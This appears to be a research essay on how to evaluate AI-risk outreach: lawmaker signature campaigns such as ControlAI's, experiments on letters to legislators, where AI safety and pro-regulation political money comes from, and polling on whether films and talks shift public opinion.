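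Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, suggests another way letters might work. He argues that politicians are particularly afraid of being blamed for a disaster if they were warned and did nothing. An email from a constituent is a written warning, so it might influence even a politician who never signs anything.

The success rate for briefings may also overstate their effect, because lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the request. But ControlAI often meets lawmakers who had never heard of the risk. If a lawmaker first hears of superintelligence at a briefing and then signs a statement about it, the briefing is very likely the reason.

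### The comparison with eight other campaigns

The same assessment compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked it among the fastest and most efficient in recent British political history. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff. ControlAI supplied much of the data and could comment on the draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism.

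The ranking depends on which politicians count. Of the eight campaigns, one signed up local councillors and another collected pledges from voters, so only six collected parliamentarians' signatures. The table compares ControlAI with the three fastest of the rest. Each annual rate is a total divided by the number of years it took to reach. The figure for ControlAI's MPs is based on the assumption that half of its 93 supporters at Westminster sit in the Commons.

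| Campaign | Lawmakers signed | Time | Lawmakers per year | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | 35 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 1 year | 87 | 87 | 3–5 |
| Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 | 10–20 |

ControlAI gained about 31 lawmakers a year for each person working on Parliament. The People's Pledge gained 17 to 29 and the Big Ask 6 to 12. Zero Hour gained 22 to 45, so it may have done better than ControlAI. If only MPs count, ControlAI's figure falls to 12, below both Zero Hour and the People's Pledge. MPs have the final say on most laws, so an evaluator who cares about legislation should look at the figure for MPs as well as the figure for all lawmakers.

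ControlAI had a harder subject, though. When it began, only one sitting legislator in the world, the US representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. Zero Hour began after Parliament had adopted a net zero target, and 61% of the public supported an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began. ControlAI's result is impressive for three people starting from nothing. The authors also call it one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction, but a comparison of recruitment speeds can't support that.

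The comparison also can't show how often a campaign that collects signatures goes on to change the law, because all eight campaigns were well known and relatively successful.

### What a signature commits a lawmaker to

Lawmakers can sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* without supporting a ban. Signatories agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A lawmaker who only wants mandatory safety tests could sign this in good faith.

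Even a leading supporter may have other priorities. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, is prominent in the campaign for the government to recognize superintelligence as a security threat. She told Ahmed (2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*) that she wanted that recognition and guardrails, but also major investment in Britain's own AI capabilities.

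*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill that would ban the development and use of superintelligence in Britain. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, had introduced the bill. The group was substantial, but smaller than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May. The government rejected the bill as the wrong approach.

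Most of ControlAI's supporters are backbenchers, who don't decide what the government does. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, by lgonza's count, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered others by nearly nine to one. ControlAI could therefore have many backbench supporters while the government still hears mostly from the industry and its allies. This doesn't prove undue influence, since ministers have good reasons to meet companies.

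Lawmakers' later actions are better evidence of support than their signatures. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March 2026, Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. These steps took more of the lawmakers' time than signing a statement, but they hadn't changed the law by May, when lgonza's assessment came out.

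Support can also disappear at an election. The Conservative Environment Network, another of the eight campaigns, had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the Conservatives' defeat in 2024. ControlAI's supporters come from several parties, which gives it some protection.

Lawmakers' signatures may also put pressure on companies. In August 2025, PauseAI UK published a letter from more than 60 politicians criticizing Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the UK AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK draws attention to the timing, but the company might have changed its practice anyway. An evaluator who adds the letter's signatories to ControlAI's 125 could count some politicians twice.

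### The Big Ask

The best British example of mass letter-writing before a law is the Big Ask, a campaign by the environmental charity Friends of the Earth for a binding climate law. It began in May 2005 with the help of the singer Thom Yorke, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. A motion in support was signed by 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act, the first national law of its kind, passed in November 2008.

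This is encouraging for anyone who wants public outreach to lead to regulation, but the letters weren't the only cause. Friends of the Earth had 120 to 150 staff and a coalition of more than 100 organizations, and most people already accepted that climate change was real. MPs risk little by signing such a motion. Nobody knows whether the government would have acted with half as many letters or none.

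The Big Ask persuaded about 310 people per MP to write. ControlAI's British subscribers sent about 15 emails per MP, even if none went to peers. At about five emails per person, that is three people per MP. ControlAI has not yet tried mass letter-writing on the scale of the Big Ask, so the small number of signatures credited to its emails is weak evidence against the tactic.

Greenpeace's more recent Climate Vote campaign shows how hard it is to reach that scale, even for an organization with at least 300 staff. Volunteers knocked on 50,000 doors and the campaign collected 223,737 pledges from voters, but supporters sent only 10,315 emails to parliamentary candidates, fewer than one for every 20 pledges.

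### Experiments on contacting legislators

Campaigners tend to write to politicians who are already wavering or sympathetic, so a link between letters and votes is weak evidence that the letters changed the votes. Daniel Bergan, who studies political communication at Michigan State University, avoided this problem by choosing at random which legislators would hear from constituents.

For his 2009 study, Bergan used an email campaign for a bill in New Hampshire. Volunteers emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators in support of the bill, and he compared their votes with those of a group the volunteers did not email. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, the legislators who were emailed received an average of only three messages, yet they were 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. If half the legislators would have voted for it anyway, an effect of that size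 would raise the share to 70%.

Bergan and Rick Cole ran a similar experiment with phone calls in Michigan in 2011. A coalition was campaigning for a law that would require schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill, and asked if they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm then connected those who agreed to the legislator's office. Bergan and Cole randomly assigned each legislator to receive either no calls or about 22, 33 or 65.

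In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, Bergan (2015) reports that legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Those who got 65 calls were no more likely to support it than those who got 22. He suggests that state legislators seldom hear from constituents on most issues, so a few calls may be enough to influence a vote. The effect didn't differ detectably by party or by how competitive the district was.

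These effects are far larger than anything ControlAI has claimed for its emails. Ten signatures among 650 MPs would be an effect of about 1.5 points. Part of the gap may come from what the constituents asked for. The American legislators had to vote on a bill already before them, whereas a British MP can ignore a request to sign a statement. The number of constituents also matters. Each member of New Hampshire's lower house represents a little over 3,000 people, so three emails on one bill are hard to miss. A British MP represents about 100,000 and has staff to handle correspondence.

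Bergan also warns that the anti-bullying bill had received little media coverage and that the parties hadn't taken clear positions on it. He expects constituents to have less influence on well-known, polarizing issues. A few emails about superintelligence might have moved an undecided legislator in 2024, when hardly anyone was writing about it. Such emails will probably matter less if the parties take opposite sides.

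Experiments on lobbying by professionals have been less encouraging. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four field experiments with three lobbyists in two American state legislatures, and found that the lobbyists' expertise had no detectable effect. This seems to contradict ControlAI's experience, in which briefings apparently produced most of the signatures. One explanation is that ControlAI's staff bring news of a subject many lawmakers know nothing about, while a lobbyist on an ordinary bill is one of several advisers. Another is that ControlAI counts signatures, which commit a lawmaker to less than a vote does. ControlAI also has no control group, so it can't tell how many of its supporters would have signed anyway as news coverage of AI grew.

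If the Michigan result holds for AI, an evaluator should count the lawmakers who hear from at least a few constituents and give less weight to the total number of messages. A thousand emails to ten MPs in university cities would do less than a thousand spread over 200 constituencies. A film with a national audience might achieve more than a local group that keeps writing to one MP, if some of the film's viewers write to theirs. The Big Ask is a reason to be cautious about this rule, because a government deciding whether to find time for a bill may care about the total even if an individual MP doesn't.

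ControlAI could test all this itself. It has about 50,000 British subscribers, or some 77 per constituency. It could ask subscribers in a randomly chosen half of the constituencies to write to their MPs, and then invite every MP to a briefing. Suppose 5% of the 325 MPs who got no letters accept, or about 16. If the letters raised acceptance by 12 percentage points, about 55 of the other 325 would accept, a difference too large to attribute to chance. If the letters raised it by one point, about 20 would accept, and chance could easily explain the difference. ControlAI would then not know whether the letters had helped a little, but it could rule out an effect as large as the ones Bergan found.

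## Count the donors

Anyone with spare money can donate after watching a film about AI risk, whatever their nationality or work experience. Donations are also easier to value than letters to lawmakers because they come in dollars. But most of the money that evaluators can trace comes from a few very rich people and from the staff of AI companies, who had many other ways to hear about the risk.

### Where the money comes from

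Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists what each of the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and what it is likely to give in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who supplies the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Wealthy donors it advises |
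| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Not listed |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100M | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Open to any donor |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1M | $4M | Open to any donor |
| Four others | $25M | $81M | Various |

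The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of it. The true total is somewhat lower, because some funders give to each other. Coefficient Giving is also growing very fast. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

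Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, appears in three rows of the table. He and his wife, Tuna, supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given to all causes since it began, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round.

Most of these funders do not seek gifts as small as $50. Coefficient Giving looks for partners who give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview opens its private funds to people who give more than $100,000. Manifund mentions no minimum for its own platform or for the Transformative AI Fund. The two expect to give out $12 million in 2026, which is less than 1% of the total, and some of that comes from large donors.

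Small gifts could total more than these figures show, because people can also give directly to a charity, pay a monthly subscription to a video channel or join a campaign group, none of which would appear in a list of grantmakers. To count that money, an evaluator would have to ask each organization how much it receives in gifts below, say, $1,000, and how many people give them.

Small gifts could fund a small group. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, which 830 people could cover by each giving £10 a month. That is nearly three times the number who marched in London in February. Gifts could also repay the cost of a film. The AI 2027 film cost $160,000 in total, or less than two cents per view, so 1,600 gifts of $100 would cover it. About one view in 5,600 would have to lead to such a gift from someone who wouldn't otherwise have donated to AI safety.

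Viewers who don't donate still bring in some money through advertising. At the $7 per thousand views that AI Species earned on a 40-minute video, the AI 2027 film would have made about $62,000, enough to pay for the direct costs but not the staff.

Large funders also pay for some of the outreach. The Future of Life Institute has a standing programme that funds people who make videos and other content about AI safety, and Coefficient Giving invites applications from media projects. An evaluator who counts the donations a channel inspires should therefore subtract the grants it receives. A channel that receives $200,000 in grants and inspires $50,000 in donations doesn't raise money overall, though it may still be worthwhile for other reasons.

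### Who paid for the pro-regulation side in 2026

Election spending is a better test of whether outreach brings in money, because US law requires some political groups to name their donors. These include super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Many of the AI groups, however, pair a super PAC with a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret.

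The largest pro-regulation network centres on one such nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). The group may spend both gifts on public education and policy work, but not on helping or opposing candidates. This restriction has less effect than it seems to, because the gifts mean the group can spend more of its other income on elections.

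Public First Action is tied to three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists everyone who had given to the bipartisan PAC by the end of September.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Six people at Anthropic, including chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million) | $3,154,900 | 64% |
| Public First Action | $1,000,000 | 20% |
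| Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of California | $500,000 | 10% |
| Two people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI | $255,000 | 5% |
| One person at the radio company iHeartMedia | $150 | 0.003% |

The person at iHeartMedia is the only donor on the list who looks like a member of the general public. If broad outreach had produced many donors to this committee, the list would include more people like that.

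But the committee received only a small part of the network's money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic had given $20 million of that, so at least $60 million came from other donors, most of them anonymous. These donors also paid for much of the election work. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in one quarter, and none of that could have been Anthropic's.

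The anonymous donors might be thousands of worried voters or a dozen rich engineers, though the engineers seem more likely. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that the publicly named donors come from the effective altruism movement and the AI safety community around San Francisco. The network also raised $20 million in ten days in June, which would have taken 200,000 gifts of $100. But this is guesswork, and Public First Action could resolve it by publishing the number and size of its gifts without naming anyone.

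Other groups had a broader base of donors. Guardrails Alliance started in June with about $5 million from technology workers, trade unions and parents (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*), and had raised $11.7 million by October (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). Its union money came from organizations of teachers and university professors. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) places it alongside Tomorrow Together, whose leaders include a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and describes the two groups' backers as tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic party donors. All ten candidates whom one or both groups opposed in the general election lost, though most were Republicans in a good year for Democrats.

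Teachers' unions and party donors are outsiders to AI safety, so their money is the best sign here that concern has spread. The cause is less clear. Gage finds that these groups worry mainly about who controls AI, while the Public First network worries about catastrophe. A union may well have joined because of its members' jobs and the children they teach, in which case a film about extinction would have had little to do with its decision.

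The industry's side relied on even fewer people. Leading the Future, the main super PAC against strict regulation, had raised $75.5 million by the end of March. According to Transformer, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together, so four people had given more than 99% of the money. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the group said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million.

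Some critics put Anthropic on the same side as these donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) adds the company's gifts to those of Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's leaders, and counts more than $180 million from AI developers and a few individuals trying to choose their own regulators. On that view, the public contributed even less to the 2026 campaign than the division into two sides suggests.

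### What persuaded the donors

Two of the pro-regulation donors have explained why they gave. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he was reacting to Leading the Future's early fundraising. He had watched the crypto industry's money influence candidates in 2024 and didn't want to see that again. Cohen similarly told Transformer that "the OpenAI/a16z PAC motivated me in particular" (a16z is Andreessen and Horowitz's firm). Eliosoff was already active in New York's effective altruism community, and Cohen is an AI policy researcher, so the industry's spending seems to have prompted both men to donate to a cause they already cared about.

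All this counts against the claim that broad outreach is a good source of funds, but less than it first appears to, because knowing a donor's employer helps explain where the money came from but not what made the donor care. An Anthropic researcher who gave $500,000 in 2026 may have read a popular book about AI risk as a student and chosen the job because of it. Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, which included employees of AI companies, found that 11% of respondents named Yudkowsky's writing among their four main influences. Publicly available writing could therefore deserve some of the credit for the insiders' gifts.

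Most of these donors are rich because they helped build a leading AI company. If a book led them to work there, an evaluator who credits the book with their donations should also count against it whatever they did to speed up the AI race.

Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, is a clearer case. He became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays online in 2009, and then arranged to meet him. Tallinn was already wealthy, and the essays changed what he did with his money. He is providing $34 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, about as much as 340,000 people giving $100 each.

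Tallinn's case shows that open writing can win over a very large donor, but not how often this happens. The essays were long and had a small, technical readership, so they were more like a specialist blog than a film seen by millions. Meeting the author may have mattered as much as reading the essays. Hardly anyone else was writing about the subject in 2009, whereas a rich engineer today would probably come across it within a week.

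Looking for more cases would be fairly easy because there are so few large donors. Longview and Coefficient Giving could ask each of their donors what first made them take AI risk seriously, when that was, and whether they think they would have done so anyway. Answers from a few dozen donors would cover a large share of the field's funding.

### Why an average per viewer misleads

When one donor can outweigh 300,000 others, the average gift says little about what a typical film will bring in. Suppose a million people watch a film about AI risk. A thousand of them give $50 each, or $50,000 in total. There is also a one-in-ten chance that the audience includes someone who will give $10 million because of the film. (All these numbers are invented.)

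The expected value of the donations is $50,000 plus a tenth of $10 million, which is $1.05 million, or $1.05 per viewer. Nine films in ten raise 5 cents per viewer, and the tenth raises $10.05. An evaluator who studies only the lucky film will overrate films almost tenfold, while one who studies only one of the others will underrate them by a factor of 21.

If each film has a one-in-ten chance of attracting a large donor, there is still a 35% chance that ten films will attract none, and an evaluator could not then tell a one-in-ten chance from no chance at all. It is better to report the income from small gifts and the chance of a large donor separately. The income from small gifts is fairly stable and can be measured for each film. The chance of a large donor is a guess and should be presented as one, with a range.

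The guess also depends on the audience. A film seen by 5 million random people may reach fewer potential $10 million donors than a podcast with 50,000 listeners in the technology industry. Someone who makes films mainly to find such a donor would probably do better to make the podcast or approach rich people directly.

### The expected wave of money

The value of one more donor depends on how much money the field already has, and it may soon have far more. In May, Ransohoff (2026) pointed out in *The third wave of American philanthropy* that the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $220 billion, that Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that Anthropic has an unusually generous donation match for employees. Ransohoff estimated the new charitable wealth at about $370 billion once both companies go public. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient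 Giving, told Smith that the donors would spend roughly $40 billion a year if they spent 10% of their assets annually.

These forecasts could easily be wrong. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* warns that they depend on the valuations of two potentially volatile companies, and that nobody knows how quickly the money would arrive. Much of the money will also go to other causes, such as curing diseases. But if only 5% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would get $2 billion a year, enough to double its present funding.

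This makes the ordinary small gift less valuable. Suppose a viewer sends $100 to a research group whose whole budget Coefficient Giving would otherwise cover. Coefficient Giving then saves $100, which it can spend on the best project it had turned down. But Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time, so another $100 may not lead to another grant. A viewer who could do grantmaking work would be far more valuable to it than one who donates.

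Timing slightly favours the small donor. Coefficient Giving also argues that money received now is worth more than money received in two years, because organizations need time to hire and expand. That is a reason to donate before the wave arrives.

Small gifts keep most of their value where large funders can't or won't pay. The company that facilitates the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants doesn't want to recommend money for work likely to "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI, which could rule out some protest groups. Other organizations need independence from the industry they want to regulate. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and some of the European institutions that host Talos fellows can't accept staff funded by a single American donor. A campaign with 10,000 supporters giving $20 each would raise a fifth of what Amodei gave to one super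 PAC, but opponents would find it much harder to dismiss as a front for Anthropic.

Federal law also limits how much one person can give to a candidate's own campaign. A billionaire can fund unlimited advertising through a super PAC but can give the candidate no more than any other donor can. For a politician who wants to regulate AI and needs to pay campaign staff, a thousand viewers who give $100 each could be more useful than another donor as wealthy as Jaan Tallinn.

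## Test whether outreach changes public opinion

A viewer who never donates or writes to a politician can still change their mind and then vote. A study of whether a film did this should separately measure changes in what viewers believe about AI risk, such as how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction, and in which policies they favour. It should also measure salience, meaning how much the issue matters to voters compared with other issues, because a viewer convinced that AI is dangerous may still vote based on something else, such as the price of groceries.

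American polls from 2026 suggest that most people already want more regulation, but few choose a candidate because of it. If so, a film could do more to change how politicians behave by making existing supporters care more than by adding supporters to an existing majority. However, salience is the hardest of the three to measure.

### Support for regulation is already broad

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March. In the survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8% said it had done too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said "too little". Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country, 43% said this.

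This support seems to hold even when voters consider a common argument against regulation, that the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. In an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, a majority preferred stricter rules despite that risk (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

Change Research had found much the same in March 2025, before AI in Context released its first film and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. Neither the film nor the book can have created the majority, although earlier outreach may have helped. In July 2023, 70% of voters in a YouGov poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The poll took its wording from a statement that the heads of the leading AI companies had signed two months earlier, amid heavy press coverage.

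Outreach has more room to change minds about stronger measures. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll of MAGA supporters in which nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% favoured a pause. A film that argues for a halt could therefore change many people's policy views, but an evaluator who asked only whether they want "more regulation" would miss the change.

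### Few voters put it first

The Argument, a political magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two issues.

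By subtraction, about 2% of voters held both views, or about 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5% put AI in their top two issues. On these rough figures, people who think AI will probably end humanity are barely more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue, and most voters who do so have some other reason. This is a correlation in one poll, but it is a bad sign for a campaign that hopes to make AI a higher priority for voters just by convincing them that the danger is real.

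Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. A colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, worried that only a crisis would change this.

Pollsters can also measure salience without offering a list of issues. In AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a December 2025 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 1,146 adults named in their own words up to five issues the government should work on. About seven in ten mentioned the economy in some form, 44% mentioned immigration and 41% health care. Women's rights or abortion was mentioned by 4%, down from 16% a year earlier. Few Americans can have changed sides on abortion in that time, so an issue can evidently lose most of its salience while opinions about it stay about the same.

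Some films seem to have made the public pay more attention to an issue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI, lists several, including *The Day After* (1983), about nuclear war, and *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), about climate change. But these are famous successes, so they are weak evidence of what an ordinary film achieves.

### Why the post-election polls disagree

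After the midterm elections of November 2026, pollsters' estimates of how many voters AI had mattered to ranged from hardly any to more than half. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares several of the polls. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The lowest figure comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, whose founder, Brent Buchanan, said that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Reason, a libertarian magazine, cites another low figure from an October NBC poll.

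| Poll | What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How big a factor AI and data centres were in the vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | How important AI data centres were to the vote | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, half the sample | How much candidates' positions on data centres influenced the vote | 57% a lot or some |
| TrueDot, other half | Whether those positions influenced the vote at all, and only then how much | 33% influenced |
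| TrueDot, 15 issues | The most important issue in the vote | 3% data centres |
| NBC, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centres |
| Cygnal | What drove the vote | 1% AI |

The middle column paraphrases the questions, and Mills doesn't give Cygnal's in full. But Buchanan's "bottom option" implies that voters chose from a list, which probably explains most of the gap. In NBC's exit poll, voters could call as many issues as they liked crucial or major. Government corruption got 90%, the cost of living 89%, the war in Iran 74% and immigration enforcement 73%. With AI and data centres included, the five shares add up to 382%, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues crucial or major. If voters have to choose one issue, the shares can't add up to more than 100%, and almost no one chooses an issue that nearly everyone ranks fourth.

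Pollsters who ask similar questions get similar answers. The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026), and the share who answered "crucial" was within a few points of the share in NBC's poll.

TrueDot's survey of 1,952 registered voters shows how much question wording matters. TrueDot randomly split the sample in two, so the 24-point difference between the halves must come almost entirely from the wording. People asked how much something influenced them tend to give it some credit, but many will say it had no influence if the pollster offers that answer first. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number, but that doesn't explain the difference between the halves.

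Another difference is that Cygnal's figure is for AI alone, while NBC combined AI with data centres, which many voters dislike for reasons unrelated to extinction. A voter who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill might choose the cost of living from Cygnal's list. Christian Britschgi makes this argument in Reason and adds that 3% is a lot for an issue nobody would have named in 2024.

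AI was probably a secondary concern for many voters in 2026 and the deciding one for very few. Cygnal's other results fit this. When the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems with a choice experiment, which doesn't ask people what influenced them. The researcher shows each person two invented candidates whose party, tax policy and position on AI are set at random, and asks which one they would vote for. If candidates who want mandatory safety tests win 53% of these contests and candidates who oppose them win 47%, then supporting the tests rather than opposing them raises a candidate's chance of winning by six percentage points. If the gap is wider among people who have seen a film, the film has raised the salience of the issue.

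### What experiments on AI risk messages have found

In March 2026, Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the book at Harvard. He gave a 13-minute talk, had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience taken on arrival and at the end. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

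Before the event, these 89 people put the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% on average, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Afterwards they put it at 56.9%. Most gave the same answer both times, but 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The effect depended on how much the participants already knew.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
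|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is encouraging for broad outreach, because most of the public has heard less about AI risk than people who attend a Harvard book talk. The figure for experts may well be due to chance, since only two of them changed their answers.

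Kestin and Soares had no control group, and people who have just listened to an author may feel pressure to agree. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average increase falls from 6.4 points to 4.4. The survey also didn't ask about any policy or voting. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, but people can call something a priority without giving up anything else for it.

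Noah Wilson ran a pilot study with a three-minute article. Afterwards, 52% of readers were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson mentions no comparison group. If readers were rating their own change, some may have reported one because they thought they were expected to.

Ten surveys of 50 people each measured beliefs before and after respondents saw various media items about AI risk. The average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, about the same increase as at Harvard from a much lower starting point.

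Experiments with control groups are more convincing, because both groups see the same news and feel the same pressure from the survey. In one such experiment on 1,200 Americans, messages about extinction from AI raised both perceived risk and support for regulation. A fearful tone raised perceived risk and support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. A hopeful tone raised support for regulation in general more than a fearful one did, partly because it persuaded people that regulation could work. The most frightening film may therefore not win the most support for a law.

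In experiments in several countries, political arguments about the economic effects of AI and automation moved people's policy preferences in the intended direction but made them less willing to take part in political action. The arguments were about jobs rather than extinction, but a campaign that relies on viewers to write letters should check whether its messages have the same effect.

These experiments tested short messages that the researchers chose, and people read them because they had agreed to take a survey. None followed the audience of a real film alongside a similar group that hadn't seen it. Future experiments of the same kind will also need larger samples to detect realistic effects. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a registered experiment, planned for 1,500 participants, with 250 in each main group. Two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 12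 points or more on a yes-or-no question, which is more than most messages achieve. Hedrih (2026) reports an experiment in which messages on other subjects, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes, moved more than 1,500 Americans by almost 10 points on average.

### How quickly persuasion fades

The second Harvard survey took place minutes after the event. A voter may see a film a year before an election, so a persuasion effect measured on the same day is an upper limit on the effect that remains when they vote.

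In the best-known test of whether persuasion fades, the governor of Texas, Rick Perry, let political scientists randomize where and when his campaign's television ads first ran in 2006. The ads clearly raised Perry's support while they were on air, but the effect had almost disappeared a week or two later. The effects of longer arguments seem to last better, and studies commonly find that about half of the initial effect persists. A half-hour film is probably more like a long article than a 30-second ad, but only a second survey of the same people, weeks later, could show whether its effect lasts.

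Suppose the AI 2027 film persuaded 10% of its viewers to support regulation, about the same share as the messages in Hedrih's report, and half of them still supported it months later. If each of the film's 8.9 million views came from a different American adult, it would have gained about 445,000 lasting supporters, at a cost of 36 cents each. Even with these generous assumptions, that is less than 0.2% of American adults, which is too small a change to detect in the Annenberg survey, with its margin of error of 3.5 points.

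A film can therefore be excellent value even if its effect is too small to show up in national polls. When national opinion moves by ten points in a few months, a handful of films can't be the main cause.

### Events, jobs and local data centres

Opinion did move that much in 2026, at least about data centres. The Annenberg survey found that 49% of Americans opposed new ones in their area in February and March. By June and July the figure was 61%, according to Novaknown's *China-Linked Bots Didn’t Create America’s Data-Center Revolt* (2026). Towns across the country also voted to restrict data centres that year.

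Most of the evidence suggests that people oppose data centres because of their local effects. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide bans on new construction softens if companies promise to pay for the electricity and limit local environmental damage. These promises would be unlikely to reassure people who mainly feared extinction, since they don't make a data centre any less useful for building superintelligence. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier, with Democrats accounting for much of the rise.

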